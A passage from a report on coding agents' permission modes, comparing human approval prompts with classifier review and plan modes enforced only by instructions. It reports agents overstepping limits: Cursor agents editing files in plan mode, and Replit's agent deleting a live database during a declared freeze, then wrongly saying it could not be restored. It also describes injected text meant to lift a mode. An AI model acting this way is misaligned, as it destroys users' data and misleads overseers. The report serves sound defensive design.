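The two rules behave differently in long sessions. If a reviewer wrongly blocks one action in a hundred, at random, Claude Code would reach twenty blocks after about 2,000 reviewed actions on average, even if nothing was wrong. Codex would average half a block in any fifty reviews, so these errors would almost never stop it. But only a session total guarantees that infrequent blocks eventually bring in a person, rather than a rolling window. An agent that runs for days might benefit from having both rules.

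Unattended runs start from a script, often at night, with nobody for the agent to ask. According to Anthropic's earlier account of the design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, it skips the blocked action and keeps working. This lets a long job continue despite a few false alarms, but repeated blocks no longer force anyone to look, so it is worth checking the record of blocked actions after an unattended run.

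If the classifier gives no answer, for example because a request times out, Claude Code refuses the action and stays in auto mode. After ten such failures in a row, it can stop the agent's turn. The agent on the shared server instead changes mode when its classifier fails. Refusing one action at a time is simpler, because the user has no mode change to notice.

### The same settings in different versions

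Claude Code's users can't expect it to behave tomorrow as it did today, whereas pilots can expect that of an autopilot. The handbook counts 63 notes about version-dependent behaviour in the documentation pages it cites, spread over roughly 160 releases.

Auto mode began as a preview. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users had to start the program with a special option before they could switch to auto mode. Anthropic had dropped that requirement by April 2026. On 7 August, it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.

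In September, sessions on Enterprise plans and sessions billed through Anthropic's developer interface still started in Manual. From version 2.1.283, auto is the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, except in organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health data, where sessions still start in Manual. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team plans.

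For users who had never chosen a mode, this change handed their decisions to a classifier, as the update does in the shared-server example. Anthropic handled the change more carefully, though. Users who had set their own default kept it, and Claude Code asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Others saw a notice the first time a session started in auto. Anthropic's main argument is that in its tests, the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. If that is right, the new default may be safer on average, but it can still surprise a user who missed the notice and walks away from the computer expecting the agent to wait.

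In September, the first Claude Code session after an upgrade to a version with the new default started in Manual, and the next session could start in auto. The program downloads a list of flags that switch features on, and it did not yet have them in the first session. A user who checked the mode only once, right after upgrading, could have wrongly concluded that later sessions would also start in Manual.

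Unattended runs had a similar hidden condition. Before version 2.1.302, they could start in auto mode if Claude Code was not downloading the flags, for instance because the user had turned off usage reporting. Few people would expect a privacy setting to change what an agent may do. These runs now start in Manual unless someone chooses otherwise, and Claude Code blocks any action that would have needed approval. A nightly script that used to finish may therefore fail after an update, but a failed job is easier to notice than an agent with more freedom than its owner intended.

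Administrators can forbid auto mode throughout an organisation. Before version 2.1.251, sessions already running in auto mode when the ban was imposed stayed in it until they ended. Auto mode is meant for long jobs, so some of those sessions could have continued for hours. An administrator who imposed the ban because of an incident might have believed the danger had passed while the agent responsible was still running in auto mode. Running sessions now leave auto mode when the ban reaches them and show a message explaining why.

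*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed Codex's "untrusted" approval policy, which asked before running any command not known to be safe. It also advises companies to search their scripts for another option that no longer exists. Removing a setting is less risky than keeping its name and changing its meaning, because a script that still uses the removed setting will probably fail visibly.

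### Claude Code and the six cockpit features

Of the six features that Leveson's group linked to mode confusion, Claude Code does best on limits to operator authority. Some 737 pilots could not get out of approach mode, but a Claude Code user can change mode at any time. The main restriction is that nobody can enter bypass, the most dangerous mode, in a session that started without it. Users also can't change the mode by asking the agent in the chat, which is useful because the agent also reads text written by strangers. Organisations can remove modes completely. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company lets its own staff choose only the read-only and project-folder sandboxes.

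Most of the indirect changes are also better labelled than their cockpit equivalents. HOLD mode on the 777 came on because a pilot moved a lever, and nothing on the lever indicated this would happen. When Claude Code changes mode after an approval, the option the user picks usually shows the new mode. The main exception is resuming auto after a pause, where the user only approves an action.

The controls are more ambiguous. In plan mode, pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves the mode without approving anything, but if the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan. Someone who dislikes a plan and tries to back out with Shift+Tab could therefore start the agent working on it. The prompt may appear just as the user reaches for the keys, much as the autopilot changed mode while the MD-88 captain was reaching for the wheel. Anthropic now warns users on its page to press Escape first, but it would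 be safer if Shift+Tab did nothing while the prompt was open.

The word "default" can also be misleading. In a settings file it selects Manual, even though the default mode is now auto. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the same setting appears in the menu as "Accept edits". The company has added "manual" as an alternative spelling for use in new files, but old files may still contain "default".

A single mode can also behave differently between sessions. In a terminal session that started with bypass available, plan mode no longer blocks edits, although the agent still has instructions not to make any. The screen reads "plan mode on" in either case, so a user can't tell from the name whether edits are blocked. By Bredereke and Lankenau's test, these are two modes with the same name.

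A status bar in the terminal always names the current mode, but someone following the session from a phone gets less reliable feedback. Before version 2.1.202, Anthropic's mobile app could show the wrong mode, although the prompts still followed the real one. Anthropic fixed that, but as of September 2026 a session never reported bypass mode to the app. If a colleague at the computer switched to bypass, the phone kept showing the previous mode, which might be Manual. The person with the phone would see no prompts and could reasonably conclude that the agent had not needed approval for anything.

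## Do approval prompts or automatic review catch more dangerous actions?

Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code depends on how often people and a classifier each stop dangerous actions. In the company's own tests, the classifier stopped far more of the clearly dangerous commands than people did. It does much worse when the danger isn't visible in the command, and people reading the same command probably do too.

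### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in 2026. They worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

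Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people rejected six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those:

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and a person to allow each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, up from 89.0% with the classifier alone. That is a very small gain for interrupting someone at every command. People rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

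Adding a person who could overrule the classifier could make things worse. If the testers had decided whether each blocked command ran, and had answered as they did in the study, 800 of the 937 would have run. A warning that the classifier had blocked a command would presumably have made some testers more careful.

Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, and the testers' own files were not at risk. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it reused a few dozen across the 1,053 trials, the classifier's 89% is less certain than the number of trials suggests. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The percentages may differ in real work,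 but the 75-point gap is unlikely to disappear entirely.

### How carefully do people read prompts?

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rejection rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, though those who got through that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

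Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. We can't tell much from this rate alone about how carefully users review the prompts, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of the company's own traffic.

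Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may, but people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the comparison doesn't measure attention to danger. The testers' results are better evidence. After 50 prompts, testers rejected 5% of dangerous commands, hardly more than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users reject.

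Developers' own accounts fit this picture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions:

- 48% said they read requests carefully
- 34% said they skim them
- 21% said they approve by default
- 34% said they had become less careful over time

People probably review prompts less carefully than they say. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so a prompt to delete a folder may get more attention than most. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. Software that turned past approvals into permanent rules could therefore keep allowing actions that the user had approved without paying attention.

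Developers who review code carefully seem almost as likely as others to approve an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Telling developers about the risks may therefore not be enough to make them read prompts.

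### Harm outside the laboratory

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

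This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it is. In manual sessions, a user's allow rules can let commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm may have come from commands the user had no chance to reject. The figures are still relevant to choosing a default, because they describe manual approval as people use it in practice.

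Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. Weak user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in the script.

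In 40% of the reports of actual or demonstrated harm where the researchers could judge recovery, nobody could fully undo the harm. People rarely report uneventful sessions, so we can't calculate how risky any mode is from these cases. But they do suggest that too many prompts can lead to accidents by driving users to switch the prompts off.

### What the classifier misses

In March 2026 Anthropic published a test of an earlier classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic had collected the actions from sessions in which an employee rejected them or someone flagged them afterwards. Because human rejections helped to select the cases, we can't use these cases to compare the classifier with people.

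In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's earlier approval of something similar as approval for the new action.

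The classifier works in two stages, and most of these errors arise in the second. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful. On its own, it missed 6.6% of overreaching actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks what the first blocked, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but lets through more of the overreaching actions. Anthropic could have chosen a stricter setting, but blocking 8.5% of ordinary actions would have interfered with long jobs and perhaps driven more users to bypass mode.

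The same mistake could happen in the shared-server example, because the request clearly permits some deletions but not deleting the tax records. The classifier in the March design received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of files or the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that neither hostile text in a file nor a persuasive agent could influence the decision. As a result, the classifier may be unable to tell that one old folder matters.

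The same limit applies to programs that do something other than what their names suggest. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a normal request leads the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an important file. With Claude Code in auto mode, 63% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so this figure doesn't measure Anthropic's classifier. But a better model would face the same difficulty if it had only the text of the command.

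They then replaced the classifier with a reviewer that first runs each command in a sandbox and reads a report of its effects. With the same models, harm fell to 7%. In one task, the user asked the agent to run "make migrate", which also dropped three tables from a database. Nothing in the command indicated this, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The reviewer blocked the command and the sandbox restored the earlier state. A person who saw only "make migrate" would probably have approved it, as the classifier did. The method can't undo effects outside the sandbox, so the researchers ran it without network access.

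### Tests with deliberate attacks

Other tests measured how well automatic review withstands attempts to defeat it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. It also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the gain did not come only from learning particular examples.

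Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which a web page or file contained hidden instructions for the agent, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models in bypass mode, so the classifier had very few successful attacks to prevent. Automatic review made a bigger difference in Codex, where it reduced the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results.

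Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI tests that gave figures similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, such as by deleting data or weakening security settings. In internal use, Codex stopped to ask a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. But testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and OpenAI doesn't expect it ever to offer guarantees.

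### Can better prompts close the gap?

People judge requests better when a prompt gives them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the attached file contained the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

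| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

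Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Better prompts also take longer to answer. Someone who answers 100 a day would spend 55 minutes on the most informative kind and 27 minutes on the shortest. Many users would probably soon start skimming.

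Even with the shortest prompts, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The most likely reason is that half of the requests were malicious, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious, and they made only 12 decisions. A developer might see thousands of harmless requests before a dangerous one, so the comparison between prompt designs is more useful than the catch rates.

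### When the classifier only asks

Automatic review can also end in a prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs using 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

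| Design | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Person writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. Some of the approvals were reasonable. For example, most participants were happy to allow a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for it.

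People who wrote rules had the weakest protection, because they used the rules mainly to put off the decision. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" in 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. The gap between this group and those who approved every action is statistically reliable, but the gap with the group that had the model is less certain.

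The study took about eleven minutes and involved no real money or data, so it didn't measure how people behave after months of use. But it shows that a reviewer's accuracy matters less if its objections only produce another prompt. When a person made the final decision, a model that caught every overreaching action gave about the same protection as no model, though with far fewer interruptions.

### More prompts, less oversight

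If people tire, asking them about more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a guard program that allows some actions and sends the rest to a person. If the person has already reviewed ℓ requests, the chance that they catch a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests they can review before they begin to tire. With C = 25, the person catches everything at first, 60% after 45 requests and 20% after 65 or more.

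A guard that sends the person too few actions lets dangerous ones through unreviewed, but sending too many wears the person out. In a simulation with 125 difficult actions and C = 25, the best policy sent 64% of them to the person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 57% through. An attacker can also exploit this fatigue, because a malicious request is more likely to succeed after many harmless ones.

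Turan's simulation shows that more prompts can reduce safety, but it doesn't show the best level of prompting because Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports another simulation with assumed fatigue, and its ranking of approval policies changed with the assumptions. Asking less often helped only if the remaining prompts were about the actions that mattered.

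Anthropic's testers did much worse than Turan's imaginary reviewer, who starts out perfect. Suppose a session has 60 prompts and the last one is for a dangerous command. If fatigue explains the whole decline, removing 50 of the harmless prompts might raise the chance of a rejection from 5% to 17%. The person would still approve the dangerous command five times out of six, so prompts would have to become more informative as well as less frequent.

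### Which mode should be the default?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues for keeping people involved, partly on the basis of industry practice. Of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions as they arose, and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions. That evidence is already dated, because Claude Code now starts with this kind of check turned on and Codex offers it as an option.

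Their stronger argument is that users know things that appear nowhere in their instructions. The firm's bookkeeper would recognise the tax folder, while the classifier might not. The classifier's trouble judging how far a user's consent extends supports this argument. But the bookkeeper's knowledge helps only if they read the prompt, and Wang and colleagues agree that current prompts encourage people to click without reading.

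A default mainly affects people who never choose a mode. Most of them are unlikely to examine every command, and some will turn the prompts off. Automatic review therefore seems the better default for ordinary coding in a project with good backups. However, the main evidence comes from the company that sells automatic review, and this judgement could change if someone independent repeated the experiment on people's own projects.

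Manual approval still makes sense for someone who carefully checks each action. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such users, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Deleting files from a server that holds a firm's only tax records calls for the same care. But users may overestimate how careful they are, since many people who review code carefully still approve actions without a close look.

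Overruling the classifier should take more than one click, whichever mode is the default. Anthropic already requires this for sending code or passwords to outsiders, which its classifier is never supposed to allow. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is more likely to make them stop and think than another prompt with "yes" as the first option.

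Making actions reversible would limit the harm when either reviewer makes a mistake. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In their tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the rest. Relying on the agent alone is riskier. When Wu, Chen and colleagues tested the same system on their 102 tasks, 35% ended in harm. A simple backup would protect the tax records whether a person or a classifier approved the deletion. It would not help with a leaked password, so requests to read or send secrets are among the few that justify interrupting someone.

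## Plan modes and code freezes that were only instructions

When the user rejects a permission prompt or the classifier blocks a command, the folder survives only because software outside the AI model prevents the deletion. Some modes have no such software. When the user selects one, the program only gives the model a written instruction not to change anything.

### Two ways to make an agent read-only

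A language model edits or deletes a file by generating a request, such as a shell command or a call to an editing tool, which the program around the model carries out. A developer who wants a read-only mode can therefore tell the model not to make such requests, or have the program block them. The program can withhold the editing tools, reject calls to them, or run commands from an account without write permission.

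Suppose the agent on the shared server is in read-only mode and wrongly concludes that the tax folder is safe to delete. If the system enforces the mode, the deletion request returns an error, but if the mode is only an instruction, nothing protects the folder except the model's compliance at that moment.

Models usually comply, so the two kinds of mode look the same most of the time. But small failure rates add up over a long job. If a model breaks the instruction at one step in a thousand, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* steps is

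1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or about 18% for 200 steps. The one in a thousand is an invented figure. The true rate probably depends on the model and on how long the conversation has lasted.

### Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025

Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined how Claude Code implemented plan mode and what text it sent to the model. He found that the mode consisted mainly of added text, which repeatedly reminded the agent not to edit anything and suggested a workflow for writing a plan. Before this, Ronacher, a programmer who had hardly used the mode, had assumed that it made the tools read-only.

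The agent still had its editing tools, which it needed because the plan is a file that it writes and revises. As far as Ronacher could tell, only the instructions kept it from editing other files.

This is one person's reading of one version. Ronacher also normally runs Claude Code with all permissions granted, and he doesn't say which were active when he looked. Anthropic's current documentation makes an exception for sessions much like his, so we can't tell whether the company has added enforcement since then or he was looking at the exception.

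### Agents that edited files while planning

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent writes a plan, the user reviews it, and building starts when the user clicks. Users of versions from November 2025 to March 2026 reported on the company's forum that the agent had started building before they clicked.

In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a user asked for a change to a plan and the agent changed the code. Cursor staff replied that they had seen this with several models and that plan mode didn't reliably stay read-only, especially in longer conversations. They suggested starting a new chat and explicitly asking for changes to the plan, but the user tried both without success. The advice suggests that the limit was largely an instruction, since a new chat would not make a software block stronger.

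Repeating the instruction didn't solve the problem either. In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed*, the agent had received several reminders when it tried to install software packages and then to delete twelve lines from a program. Plan mode was supposed to prevent both actions, but the user cancelled the first command, and the second failed because it needed an administrator's password.

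A user reported in *Plan mode allows editing files still* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was especially prone to editing files in plan mode. Staff recommended switching to a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. They also suggested Cursor's Ask mode for looking at files safely, and the user replied that it had worked.

Some reports describe a different fault, in which the mode itself seems to have changed. The user who complained about the packages later saw the button change from "Plan" to "Agent" without touching it. Another user, in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, returned to find about 50 new files from a half-finished plan.

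A third case shows how this might happen. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, Baumgarten reports writing "let's use it" about a heading for the plan, after which the agent carried out the whole plan. Cursor's reminders, as other users quoted them, included an instruction to go ahead if the user wanted the model to begin. Leaving plan mode therefore depended on how the model interpreted the user's message, and it misinterpreted this one. Blocking edits in plan mode would not help here unless the software also kept the agent from leaving the mode by itself.

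We can't tell from these reports how often plan mode failed, and the causes are uncertain because two of the users had their agents write much of the analysis. But Cursor staff confirmed that the agent sometimes edited files in plan mode.

Cursor has since changed the mode, and staff told both Baumgarten and Pineiro (the latter in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*) that an update had addressed the problem. The user who had reported the changing button said it had not happened again in a week of heavy use.

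In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Bhatt had persuaded the agent to write files in plan mode. Bhatt asked for limits in the software instead of in the instructions, and proposed allowing edits only to plan files. The reply was that plan mode now edits only Markdown files, a common plain-text format. This is an improvement, but project documentation is often in Markdown, and so are many of the files that contain instructions for agents.

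GitHub's command-line Copilot agent had a similar problem. armaansood reported in *Agent Ignored PLAN Mode and Implemented Without User Approval* that it wrote a plan and immediately carried it out. GitHub changed plan mode in July 2026 to block any built-in tool call that would change the project, including shell commands, according to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.71-2*. Tools from outside services can still make changes.

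### What plan modes block now

Anthropic says that in most Claude Code sessions, the program blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Shell commands are harder to restrict, because the agent needs some of them to explore the project. Normally the classifier reviews them. If auto mode is unavailable, or the user has turned off the classifier during planning, Claude Code asks the user before running any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only ones.

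The exception is a terminal session with bypass mode available, where all edits and nearly all shell commands the agent attempts go through without a prompt. This exception doesn't apply to unattended runs or to the chat panel in VS Code.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't give a reason for the exception, but Ronacher's experience suggests one. Early versions of plan mode kept asking for approval even though he had granted every permission, which annoyed him so much that he stopped using it. People who choose bypass mode don't want prompts, but they may still expect a planning mode to prevent edits. Bypass mode is common, so this could affect many people, though it is unknown how many bypass users also use plan mode.

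xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026) describes another partial limit. Its agent can edit only the plan file until the user approves, but the shell can still write files, and any subagents can use editing tools. xAI states this openly, which is helpful, but a user who has only seen the word "plan" on the screen wouldn't know it.

| Agent | Editing tools while planning | Shell commands while planning |
|---|---|---|
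| Claude Code, most sessions | No edits to the project until the user approves the plan | The classifier reviews them, or the user approves those not known to be read-only |
| Claude Code, terminal session with bypass available | Only an instruction not to edit | Only an instruction, with a few exceptions |
| GitHub Copilot, command line | No edits to the project | None that would change the project |
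| xAI's agent | The plan file only | Whatever the permission mode allows, including writing files |

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. The agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. After nine days, it deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

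Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) describes as a "code and action freeze", intended to prevent any changes to live systems. According to SaaStr's own account, Replit offered no way to enforce one. The freeze consisted only of messages to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent had already changed code despite them.

The software did not stop the agent from changing live data. The app used a single database for both testing and live use, which SaaStr had not realised, so the agent could run destructive commands on real records while it was supposedly just developing. Frozen and unfrozen were barely two modes by Bredereke and Lankenau's test, because the only difference was how likely the agent was to attempt a change.

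When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after seeing empty query results. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told him that restoring the data was impossible, but he then restored it himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to posts quoted by NDTV, the company began separating development databases from live ones that weekend. Masad also promised better tools for restoring data and a planning-only mode. Tessl reported in October 2025 that Replit had released the planning-only mode.

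The separation is the change that would have saved SaaStr's data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. These limits apply whether or not anyone has declared a freeze, so the user doesn't have to choose the right mode or remember which one is active.

The agent's changes can still delete live data. If the agent removes a column from the development database, Replit removes it from the live one when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could lose data, offers to test them on a temporary copy and waits for approval, but approval helps only if the user reads the warning. Some older apps made by copying another app also kept sharing the original app's database, even in their live versions, until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

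Planning mode would have let Lemkin discuss the app without risking changes. SaaStr doubted that it would be a true code freeze, and the company is probably right if the user has to leave planning mode to get any work done. Someone who wants the agent to fix one page and leave everything else alone needs a way to limit which files it can change, and planning mode doesn't provide one.

The danger exists outside Replit too. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that tried, on its own initiative, to change the structure of a live database.

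### Declaring a freeze in Claude Code

A Claude Code user can also state a limit in the chat, such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to send code to the shared copy of the project. In auto mode, the classifier treats this as a reason to block matching actions. The limit is stronger than an instruction alone because a second model checks each action against it. The agent can't lift the limit by deciding that some condition has been met.

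The limit can still be lost, because the classifier finds it by rereading the conversation. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code condenses the older messages and may remove the one that stated the limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

Auto mode also doesn't send ordinary edits inside the project folder to the classifier, so a code freeze such as "don't change any code" would be only an instruction for most of the edits it was meant to prevent. Plan mode would be a better choice if bypass isn't available in the session.

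### Who must not be able to change the mode

Enforcing a mode's limits does little good if the agent can switch to a looser mode. The agent should be free to switch to a stricter one. Both Claude Code's agent and xAI's can enter plan mode on their own, which at worst wastes some time. Leaving plan mode should require an explicit user action, such as pressing a button to approve the plan. Baumgarten's case showed that a sentence the model interprets as approval isn't enough.

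The agent also shouldn't be able to get the same result indirectly. By default, Claude Code's classifier is supposed to block attempts to operate the program's own controls or to start another agent with its checks turned off. The classifier is a model and makes mistakes, so fixed rules would be better for blocking these attempts where software can recognise them.

Files that the agent reads must not change the mode either. An instructed mode is especially vulnerable to this because it exists only as text, alongside the text of every file and web page the agent has opened. A file containing the words "the user has approved the plan" could lead the agent to act despite the instruction to wait. An enforced mode is a value stored in the program, and reading a file doesn't change it.

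Project settings need the same caution, because they come with code that strangers may have written. Claude Code already ignores project files that set auto or bypass mode, but it accepts those that set plan mode. This is sensible, because a stranger who can only make the agent more cautious can't do much harm. Developers have found and patched flaws that let something other than the user loosen an agent's limits.

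### When an instruction is good enough

Instructions are more flexible than software limits. A user can tell an agent to leave anything related to billing alone, even if no list of files defines what that covers. An agent planning a repair may also need to run the project's tests, which often write temporary files. A strict read-only rule would block the tests, but a model following instructions can usually work out that it may run them without rewriting the program.

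Strict limits can also break useful functions. The GitHub user Arithmomaniac reported that an earlier version of Copilot's plan mode cut the agent's tools from about 47 to four. The agent could no longer collect results from other agents it had started, but it kept the shell, which can write files. *Plan mode cannot edit plan files (.plan.md) even though it’s supposed to* describes the opposite of Cursor's usual problem.

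Ronacher questions whether planning needs a separate mode. He prefers to ask the agent for a plan in an ordinary file that he can read and edit, and he thinks a short prompt could reproduce most of what plan mode does. That seems fine for someone who watches the agent and keeps the project under version control, because they can undo an unwanted edit in a few minutes.

The argument is much weaker for a live database or a folder with no backup, where one lapse may do permanent damage. It also depends on the user knowing that the limit is only an instruction. Ronacher found this out by examining the program, but most users will judge by the mode's name and may therefore leave the agent unattended.

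An agent can also explore without being trusted to leave the files alone. If the program runs commands in a disposable copy of the files, as Tether does, tests can write to the copy without changing the original.

The instruction is worth keeping even when software enforces the mode. An agent that doesn't know it is in read-only mode may keep trying edits that the software rejects, or look for another way to make them.

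## How to specify and record a mode change

Software can enforce every limit of a mode and still let the wrong party change the mode, or let the mode change without anyone noticing. The systems in the earlier cases handle these risks very differently. In the table, "raising autonomy" means moving to a mode where the system does more without asking a person.

| System | Who can raise autonomy | Can it rise without a person choosing it? | Display | Fallback | What is on record afterwards |
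|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner autopilot | Pilots | The autopilot switches between automatic modes by itself | Abbreviations on each pilot's screen | Pilots fly by hand | Flight data and cockpit voices |
| Patriot | Commanders and crews | No known case | Not clear from public accounts | None known | Little: one battalion's data recorders reportedly all failed |
| Armed drones | Operators and commanders | Some carry on attacking after losing their radio link | US rules require "transparent feedback" | US rules: end the attack or get new input | No public standard |
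| Tesla Autopilot | Driver | No | Symbols on the screen, and sounds | Driver takes over, sometimes unknowingly | Depends on the car and its mobile signal |
| Level 3 car under UN Regulation 157 | Driver | No | Status signal, and a takeover request that grows stronger | Car slows down and stops | Each switch on or off, and how the driver did it |
| Claude Code | User or organisation; a project file for some modes | An update can change the default | Status bar, but the phone app never shows bypass mode | Asks the user, or refuses the action | Session history and blocked actions |

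Much of the difference comes from how long a person has to react. The crew of Asiana 214 had only seconds, as did most of the Tesla drivers who accidentally cancelled the steering. People in a vehicle therefore have to notice a mode change almost immediately, and the fallback has to work even if they don't.

A coding agent may run all night with nobody watching its display. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an international scientific assessment which found that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. But most agents can wait. If a clean-up job stops at midnight, the firm loses a few hours, whereas a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Designers can therefore put stricter conditions on an agent's mode changes than on a car's. There are exceptions, such as an agent repairing a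 hospital's booking system overnight.

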